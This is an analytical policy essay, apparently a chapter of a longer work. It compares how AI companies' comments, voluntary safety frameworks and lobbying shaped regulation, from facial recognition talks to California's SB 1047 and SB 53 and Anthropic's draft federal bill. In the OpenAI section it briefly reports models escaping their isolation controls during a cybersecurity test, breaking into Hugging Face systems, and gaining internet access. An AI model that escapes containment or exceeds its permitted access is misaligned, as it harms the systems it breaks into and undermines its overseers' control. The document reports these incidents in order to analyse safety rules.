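If information capture works through public comments, companies' comments on AI policy should contain a lot of technical evidence. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026). They searched the US government's official journal for AI and related terms, such as "large language model", and kept 40 dockets, which are the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information. In each case, the agency had responded in some way, for example with a report.

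These dockets had received 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed copies from mass campaigns and any attachments after the first. That left 2,664 comments.

The researchers marked up the evidence in 101 comments by hand, which gave 4,813 examples of citing sentences, links and footnotes. They then used a language model to extract the same items from every comment. Checked against the hand-marked set, the model found 81% to 90% of the items, depending on the kind, and 80% to 82% of what it returned was correct. The researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. They then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length and for differences between dockets and between organisations.

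The table shows how many sources the model predicts for a comment of typical length, and how often each group cited research compared with business.

| Commenter | Sources cited in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited (business = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.1 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 |
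| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 |

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other kind of organisation, and they relied mostly on websites. They didn't cite their own work unusually often, although Tran and colleagues had expected them to, because an earlier study had found that the food industry did so in its comments on public health. Of the 779 commenters the team checked, 38 made 55% of all the citations to a commenter's own work, and only 10 of those 38 were businesses.

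These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies overwhelm regulators with studies. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for public comments *alone* as a means of information capture. They also point out that the companies offer limited evidence despite calling for "evidence-based policymaking".

The study is a weaker test of information capture than it first seems. Wagner's theory is about total volume, but the study compares comments at equal length, which removes differences in volume. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group, and trade associations submitted others. Counting citations also misses the evidence behind many feasibility claims. A developer that says a test would occupy its security team for four months has no article to cite, and the regulator has no way to check the claim. A company can therefore have an information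 advantage even when its comment has few citations, because the advantage comes from its private information rather than from how much it submits.

Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any of this evidence changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not led to regulation. They also didn't record which policies the commenters wanted. The "honest brokers" in their title are people who keep a range of options open for policymakers. Without that record, the term is a generous description of civil society, because a campaign group can cite 20 different sources that all support the same option.

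### The facial recognition talks

An agency can also ask companies and campaigners to write a text together. In December 2013 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, announced talks on a voluntary code of conduct for companies that use facial recognition. The meetings began in February 2014.

The privacy groups wanted an *opt-in* rule, requiring companies to get a person's permission before using facial recognition to identify them. Industry called this impractical. According to Politico's *Facial recognition talks in turmoil as privacy groups bail*, Carl Szabo of NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, said it would be onerous to get consent in advance each time. Biometric Update reported that NetChoice gave the example of people needing written consent from friends and family before tagging them in a photo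 album.

That objection is fair for a rule that covers photo albums, so the advocates raised a much narrower case, in which a company that a person has never heard of identifies them by name as they walk down a public street. According to the advocates' joint statement, published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), the industry participants would not accept an opt-in rule even there. The EFF pointed out that Illinois and Texas already required consent for commercial facial recognition. Alvaro Bedoya of Georgetown University complained that the trade associations' position protected privacy less than their own members' practices did (*CIO's Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*). As in Australia, the most reluctant members may have set the associations' position.

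All nine advocates who had taken part throughout walked out of the talks on 16 June 2015, after 16 months. In *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, Grant (2015) called the process "inherently flawed" because companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business. If the talks failed, companies outside the few states with relevant laws could carry on as before.

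The others continued without them, and on 15 June 2016 "a group of stakeholders" reached consensus on a final text, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, the official record of the talks. The text, *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, has no consent rule. It encourages companies to consider several factors, the first of which is "voluntary or involuntary enrollment". It also encourages companies that identify people to let those people control whether outside firms get their facial data.

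The document says it is so general because facial recognition has many different uses, and detailed practices are "not feasible or practical" across all of them. That may well be true, but it is only an argument against a single detailed rule covering every use. It doesn't explain why the document couldn't include a rule for using facial recognition on strangers in the street.

### What the walkout achieved

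The walkout brought the dispute into the national press and made it harder to present the result as a compromise. Bedoya said that without consumer groups, the talks would be an "industry" stakeholder process. When the recommendations came out, the Consumer Federation of America called them proof that people needed privacy laws in its *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016). But the walkout didn't save the opt-in rule, and nobody who remained had a strong reason to ask for it.

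Staying would probably not have saved it either, since 16 months of argument had failed to win even the narrowest version. Advocates who stayed might have won smaller concessions, such as a right to have one's facial data deleted, but only by putting their names to a text they thought inadequate.

A threat to leave gave developers much more leverage in the negotiations over the EU's code of practice than it gave privacy groups in the facial recognition talks. The EU drafters needed the developers' signatures, whereas the companies in the facial recognition talks could adopt a voluntary code without any privacy group's approval.

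### The lawsuit that won consent

Meanwhile, Facebook users in Illinois were seeking the same rule in court. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get informed consent before collecting scans of people's faces. The users sued Facebook over a feature that recognised people in photos and suggested their names.

The two sides agreed to settle for $550 million in January 2020, but Judge James Donato refused to approve the deal that June. He later approved a second deal for $650 million. According to Biometric Update's *After final approval in $650M biometric data privacy suit, Facebook seeks arbitration*, he had considered the first too light, and the new agreement made face recognition opt-in. Facebook also had to delete users' existing face templates unless they gave express consent after a separate notice, the law firm Knobbe Martens reports. A Facebook product manager testified that the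 change to the default setting would apply worldwide.

Facebook, one of the world's largest internet companies, was therefore able to ask for consent for photo tagging, which NetChoice had given as an example of overregulation. When Facebook closed the feature in November 2021, it announced that more than a third of its daily users had opted in. But Facebook was asking its own account holders, and a shop that scans everyone who walks in would find it much harder to ask first.

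The main difference between the two negotiations was what would happen if they failed. The Illinois law sets damages of $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, according to the law firm Hunton. At one violation per user, Facebook would owe between $1 billion and $5 billion for every million users. In the NTIA talks, the companies stood to lose almost nothing if no deal was reached. The users' lawyers could also expect a share of any settlement, so they could afford to argue for years, while the privacy groups had to pay for their own time. The judge could refuse a weak deal, much as Australia's regulator refused weak codes, but NTIA had only convened the talks and could not impose its own rule if it disliked the result.

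The comparison is not entirely even because the NTIA talks were supposed to produce new rules for a whole industry, whereas the lawsuit was about whether one company had broken an existing law. Illinois legislators had required consent in 2008, when few companies used facial recognition and so few had much to lose. Facebook and others later tried several times to get the legislature to weaken the law, according to Illinois PIRG, a consumer group that defended it. In the lawsuit, Facebook could negotiate with the users over how much to pay and which data to delete, but the users could not waive the consent requirement for everyone else in Illinois.

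## Commitments whose feasibility companies judge themselves

AI developers' safety promises are a form of self-regulation, and the developers can waive most of them. Facebook did not have that option with the consent rule in Illinois, because the state's legislators had written it. Since 2023, AI developers have made such promises mainly in *frontier safety frameworks*, published policies on how a company will test its most capable models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply.

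Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. More followed after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to write them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve companies with a framework and six, including Mistral, that had promised one but not published it.

### How a framework works, and where it can give way

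A framework normally lists the dangers the company will look for and sets a risk threshold for each. For models that reach a threshold, the company promises safeguards such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers and better security against theft. The framework also names who decides, and it may commit the company to pause if the safeguards aren't ready.

A company can loosen any of these parts without openly breaking its word. It can promise safeguards "as appropriate", write that it "may consider" a pause, or promise to develop a safeguard later without describing it. It can also revise the framework before a promise falls due.

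Some frameworks also let a company consider its rivals' conduct. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 95%, 90% and 70% of dangerous requests. If each developer may match its weakest rival, the first two can drop to 70%. If a newcomer then releases a model that blocks only 40%, all three can drop to 40% without violating their frameworks.

Companies use similar wording in joint promises. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate". According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Outside testing may well be inappropriate for a small update to an old model, but a developer could also use that phrase to exempt a new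 model.

### The best promise on each point

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company defines how much risk it will accept. Each score ran from 0 to 100%, and a firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" doing something. The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the framework from Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%.

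The researchers then took the best score any company had earned on each criterion. Suppose one company scores 80 on governance and 20 on security, and another scores the reverse. Each averages 50, but a company that copied the better practice on each criterion would score 80. For the twelve real frameworks, this method gives 54%, three times the median score.

| Area | Best of each company | Median | Gap in points |
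|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Safeguards | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Finding risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Measuring risks and setting limits | 39% | 17% | 22 |

If a developer tells an official that it can't commit to having a senior executive in charge of risk, the official can point to Anthropic, which scored 75% on that criterion while the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies also scored zero on internal audit. Other industries have had risk officers and auditors for decades, so technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the low governance scores. It better explains the last row, where even the best promises score only 39% and some of the methods don't exist yet.

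The 54% figure does not show, though, that every company could easily reach that score. A company that can afford each measure separately may not be able to afford all of them together, and measures that suit a large developer may not suit a small one. Some of the gap would appear even if all twelve frameworks were equally good, because graders make errors and picking the best of twelve scores tends to select the generous ones. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

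The comparison gives no information about the remaining 46 points. For example, no company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet. That could be because such a process is infeasible for AI, or because no developer wanted to promise one.

A written promise also doesn't prove that a company keeps it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing the evaluation results it had promised in its framework. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published the month after the model. So an official who cites a rival's promise shows only that one company was willing to write it down, which is weaker evidence of feasibility than Google Drive's scanning of stored files in the Australian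 case.

The error can also go the other way, because some companies may do more than they promise. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

### Anthropic's security promises

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has more documented revisions than most. In the version of 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its strongest models. The standard no longer required protection against employees with access to the systems that process a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and announced it had put the standard into effect.

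Anthropic described the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that outsiders didn't know how many employees had such access, and that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement just before it has to meet it. Anthropic may have had a sound technical reason, since a skilled thief who already has legitimate access is very hard to stop. But outsiders can't tell from the timing whether a company is correcting an unrealistic standard or escaping an inconvenient one. Stelling and colleagues make a similar point about revisions in general and want companies to publish a justification with each change.

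The larger revision came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compare the old policy with the new one.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause, with an exception for rivals' conduct | No promise to pause |
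| Protection against theft by states | A commitment for more capable future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Models that can automate AI research | Anthropic must show that it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic pursues its own published goals, and recommends a "strong argument" for safety to the industry |
| Reporting | Documents on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months |

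Anthropic had already widened the exception for rivals' conduct. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being close to causing a global catastrophe. In the second version, from October 2024, it applied if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have lobbied the US government for regulation.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

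The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and explains this as a collective action problem. The policy argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

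Anthropic also argues that its old policy discouraged honest judgments about whether a model had reached a threshold. Declaring that it had could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive to conclude that it hadn't. The same problem affects any commitment where the company bound by it also judges whether it applies. Anthropic reduced the problem by weakening the consequences of reaching a threshold, though it could also have let somebody else make the judgment.

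Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, also argued on technical grounds that level 5, the strictest on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND, isn't currently possible. If so, Anthropic was right not to promise it. But Anthropic also moved level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states, to the recommendations. Its main reason was the burden of adopting level 4 alone, which is an argument for a rule that binds everyone.

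Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research group GovAI, disliked the revision at first but came to view it more positively. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that a company would break. They also note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to try to match a rival's better ones if the cost is comparable. In the three-developer example, such a clause would raise the weaker two towards 95%, although each would decide for itself what counts as comparable.

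They mostly criticize Anthropic for not making commitments it could have made without waiting for anyone, such as employing a minimum number of safety staff or requiring its board to approve the release of very capable models. Neither would have cost much or put it far behind its rivals. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development for January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and it has drafted a bill of its own.

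Anthropic also made some promises that apply only when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. Promises like this can fail even if everyone is sincere. If four developers each promise to adopt level 4 security once the other three have it, none of them will ever start. They could all start if each promised to adopt it by a certain date, provided that the others made the same promise and somebody checked. Anthropic thinks outside bodies should ideally judge whether each developer's safety arguments are good enough.

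In February, Anthropic argued that broad outside review of its risk reports wasn't feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund answered that a commitment to hire such organisations would help to create them. By November, four outside groups had joined OpenAI's pilot, according to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Reviewing a company's whole assessment of risk is a bigger job, but the lack of assessors looks less serious than it did in February.

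### Moving thresholds and early finishes

A company can also make a promise stricter or looser by redefining when it applies. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured against the average pace from 2018 to 2024. By July, Anthropic had changed the baseline to the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI.

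The baseline matters because yearly gains multiply. In an example in the policy, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two years of that progress in one would be 9 × 9 = 81. If the 2018 to 2024 pace had been fourfold a year (an invented figure), the earlier threshold would have been 4 × 4 = 16. A year of thirtyfold progress would then pass the earlier threshold but miss the later one. A reader who saw only the phrase "two years of progress in one" would miss this difference. The change doesn't necessarily make the policy weaker overall, because the July policy also counts the threshold as met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost.

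Anthropic also publishes safety goals, which it calls ambitious but not binding, and grades itself on them. In February 2026 it set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that found at least as many ways round its biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme. It had "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic slightly underestimated what it could do, as the makers of PVC did on a much larger scale. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

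Anthropic has also stopped some work since giving up its promise to pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also delayed training its next model by six weeks. A short pause by one company is therefore feasible, at least for a developer in a strong position. The old promise would have been much harder to keep, because the pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however long that took.

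### OpenAI's exception and its stricter rules

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

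A reasonable argument for this is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm once attackers can get dangerous help from a rival's model. But the last condition still allows protection to decline. In the earlier example, a developer that blocks 95% of dangerous requests could drop to 71% and still be more protective than the rival at 70%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken the whole industry's standards over time. The public announcement is probably the most useful check here, because outsiders would at least learn which rival OpenAI was reacting to and what it was giving up.

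In 2026 OpenAI made some of its rules stricter after incidents involving its own models. During a cybersecurity test in July, its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face. In September another model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out stricter rules. The company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model also has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI made the changes because it concluded from the July incident that isolation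 alone can't contain highly capable models. The company now monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools.

Disconnecting a training run from the internet required no new technology. OpenAI could probably have done it before July if it had accepted the extra burden, which may be considerable, since a model that has to learn to use the web then needs a realistic substitute for it. The incidents seem to have changed what the company was willing to do more than what was technically possible.

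Other parts of the new approach are still hard. OpenAI wants *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. It still said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by practising tasks. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, though presumably not yet to the standard of aviation. Starting with a version the company can manage and then improving it is a better response to a technical obstacle than dropping the measure.

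As with the frameworks, outsiders would need independent audits to confirm that OpenAI follows these rules, and the company can relax them as quickly as it adopted them.

### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's objections

In late 2026, one developer's proposal came up for judgment by another. On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep people in charge. Altman and Brockman also argued that cautious companies fall behind without shared rules, and said that OpenAI's own pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people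 AI can get*).

The proposed metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has two words, and before seeing each one, the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. Its perplexity is the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4, so on average it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*.

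OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure on 22 November and published the company's own figures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he admitted that the figures help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that. He wanted companies to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity "and other measurements" until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

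Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not what the model gains later from reinforcement learning. He also thought companies could easily game the measure and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be less safe.

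*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the first point. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three of Anthropic's own models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

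### Telling a sound objection from a self-serving one

An official might reasonably suspect Kaplan's motives, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would be bound by the limit. That suspicion matters less because his evidence rests largely on losses that OpenAI published. Pachocki had also listed progress outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his own proposal, which makes Kaplan's objection on that point much more believable.

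People outside both companies share some of the objections. Larsen, Lifland and Westover wrote *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) for the AI Futures Project, a group that wants AI progress to slow down. They agree that a company could game the measure. In their extreme example, a model that never uses the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would stay within any limit, however capable it was. They add their own objection that companies could keep discovering better training methods while the limit applied, then leap ahead once it was lifted.

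Larsen and colleagues still support the limit. They think auditors would probably notice crude cheating, and that the companies could add other limits later. They consider the proposal incomplete because it omits reinforcement learning, but not harmful. They prefer their own rival proposals, so their support for this one is fairly good evidence that its flaws aren't fatal.

If Kaplan is right about the side effects, they would be a stronger reason to reject the limit, since a rule that drove companies to riskier training could leave the public worse off, as the faulty truck brakes did. Nobody has tried such a limit, so the size of that effect is unknown. Larsen and colleagues accept that a narrow limit could crowd out better ones, but they expect the benefit of a first shared standard to outweigh that risk.

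When a company objects to a limit, the alternative it proposes is also some evidence of its motives. Faisal reports that Kaplan proposed three measures instead of a single cap on loss: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would restrict Anthropic too, and they cover more of the danger than the cap does. But a company can delay a limit indefinitely by asking for a better one, so officials could ask any objector whether it would accept the flawed limit until the better one is ready.

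It would also help to know which company the limit would hurt most. Outsiders can't yet tell whether a given limit would stop Anthropic's next model, OpenAI's or neither, because the two companies measured loss on different data and in different units for their published curves. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared set of texts for testing every developer.

The publications weaken one common excuse for secrecy. Companies rarely share their loss figures, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for doing so even though it put the company at a real disadvantage. OpenAI's competitor published its own figures within two weeks. In the proposal that prompted the disclosures, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that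 broke the rules. Kaplan wants independent auditors inside the companies to verify the measurements, and Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit only if a third party decides whether a developer has crossed it.

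## AI laws that developers draft, amend or oppose

Developers can't rewrite laws the way they can rewrite their own promises, so they try to influence bills before they pass. Legislatures publish successive versions of a bill, so anyone can check which clauses legislators removed after companies objected. In 2024, California's legislature softened an AI safety bill, SB 1047, after developers sent letters about it, but the governor still vetoed it. A milder bill, SB 53, became law in 2025.

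### SB 1047 before and after the letters

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down and, in later versions, hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have fined a developer for inadequate precautions before anyone was harmed.

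Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In July 2024, Anthropic offered to support it if it was amended. According to a passage quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a LessWrong forum discussion, the company wanted the bill to rely on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Developers would choose their own precautions, and the state would hold them responsible if they caused a catastrophe. Anthropic's reason was that such catastrophes were still hypothetical and the industry was still working out the best precautions.

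It is reasonable to worry about writing immature methods into law. But liability deters the largest disasters least, because a developer cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

Wiener accepted several of the changes in August 2024 and said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. The table traces the main provisions through SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 before August 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 (2025) |
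|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before any harm | Yes | Only for an imminent threat to public safety | Yes, but only for breaking reporting duties or the developer's own framework |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | "Reasonable care" | None |
| New state agency for frontier models | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | Yes | No |
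| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who handle safety risks |

The amendments removed SB 1047's new agency and most of the enforcement that could happen before any harm occurred, but they kept the audits and the shutdown requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it classified models by size and cost rather than by whether they were used in risky settings. Nancy Pelosi and some well-known academics had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to say how much the companies' lobbying contributed to the veto.

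Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his own account of these events in a post on 7 December 2026, which appears in Chinese translation in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He writes that Anthropic soon concluded that the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that all the large companies, which did not yet include Anthropic, detested it. Amodei wrote most of the amendment letter and tried to talk the other companies out of their opposition, but they decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic then sent a cautiously supportive letter, and Amodei phoned the governor.

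Amodei was judging political feasibility, and the main obstacle he describes was other developers' opposition. Suppose four large companies would tolerate bills up to strictness 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. A legislator who needs only one of them to stay neutral can go up to 5, while one who needs all four can't go beyond 2. Amodei's rule is therefore fairly favorable to strict bills, but it still lets the industry decide how strict a law can be, whatever engineers think of the measures in it.

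### What came back in SB 53

After the veto, a working group appointed by Newsom recommended more transparency from developers. Anthropic welcomed its draft report and described transparency as potentially low-cost and high-impact. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was mostly about transparency. Its July 2025 version would also have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

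When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading developers already followed. The law therefore required little extra of them, although it made those practices harder to abandon. For example, a large developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In the earlier example of a developer that counts only its own share of the benefit, incident reports and published frameworks also passed the screen, while outside testing failed. The match is suggestive, but the governor's veto explains it about as well. Wiener's previous bill had included audits and failed, so he had strong reason to write one that Newsom would sign.

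The audits were probably feasible. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, three years before the date the legislature considered and then dropped. The agreement is voluntary, so it doesn't prove the companies could have met every requirement of the draft.

Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic settled for a weak law. He writes that the company had prepared a stronger draft, which Wiener used as one of his sources, and that Wiener had to compromise until another large developer was at least neutral. In his view, SB 53 was a beginning that allowed Anthropic to push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and to help pass the country's strongest law in Illinois. If so, the weak law did not block stronger ones in the way critics of such compromises often fear. But a series of alarming incidents in the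 summer of 2026 also made strict laws more popular, and nobody knows what legislators would have done that year if SB 53 had failed.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

A federal law could override, or *preempt*, all of these state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have partly preempted them. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act.

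Many advocacy groups wanted more. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for, at a minimum, government-written safety standards that bind companies, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than Congress (ARI, 2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic was showing congressional offices its own confidential draft, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), independent evaluators would have registered with the Commerce Department and assessed the developers and their models. They would have had to report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The government could have blocked a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously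 injured. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds the draft much weaker overall than the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The table lists the clauses he discusses.

| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
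| Assessment by outside evaluators | Required | Required | Neither |
| Who may evaluate | Evaluators certify themselves | Evaluators must meet standards and get a licence | FRONTIER |
| Blocking a model | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Fewer obstacles, according to critics | FRONTIER |
| State laws on frontier AI, such as SB 53 | Overridden | Overridden | Neither |
| State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Barred | Not barred | FRONTIER |
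| Company security | Good provisions | Weaker | Anthropic's draft |
| Escaped models and automated AI research | Covered | Weaker | Anthropic's draft |

#### Evaluators who certify themselves

Anthropic's draft would let a developer pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition is sensible but leaves a gap, because the evaluator may also want next year's contract. Suppose one firm spends four months on an assessment and often finds serious problems, while another spends two weeks and rarely finds any. If both can certify themselves, a developer in a hurry will hire the second and still comply fully with the law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

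The weakness also affects the rest of the bill, because Commerce would rely heavily on what evaluators saw inside the company. An undemanding evaluator could leave Commerce with nothing to take to court. Only Congress could have fixed this later, because the draft never allowed Commerce to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

#### A court order to block a model

To block a model, Commerce would have had to make its own detailed case in court, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would not have had to defer to Commerce or the evaluator, but would have had to consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

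Suppose a model has a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of damage within a year, and blocking it would cost the developer and its customers $500 million. The expected damage is $2 billion, four times the cost of blocking the model. But a judge might decide that a 2% chance is not an "imminent" risk, and Commerce would then lose before anybody compared the two figures. Even if the risk qualified, the draft would direct the judge to consider the $500 million but not the danger. A judge would surely hear about the danger anyway, so this omission probably matters less than the word "imminent".

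Anthropic had some reason to fear a government that could block models at will. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was already fighting that decision in court. Hashim describes the draft as the work of a company that a capricious executive branch had targeted. A court hearing protects developers from political revenge, but it also makes a model that really is dangerous harder to stop.

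#### State laws

The draft would have overridden state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. It would have left child safety and civil rights laws in place. It would also have barred states from suspending a model, which Calvin thought might make it harder for a court to restrict a dangerous model than under existing law.

### Anthropic's answer

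Anthropic's first response was to stand by the draft. A spokesperson said it represented the company's published policy framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

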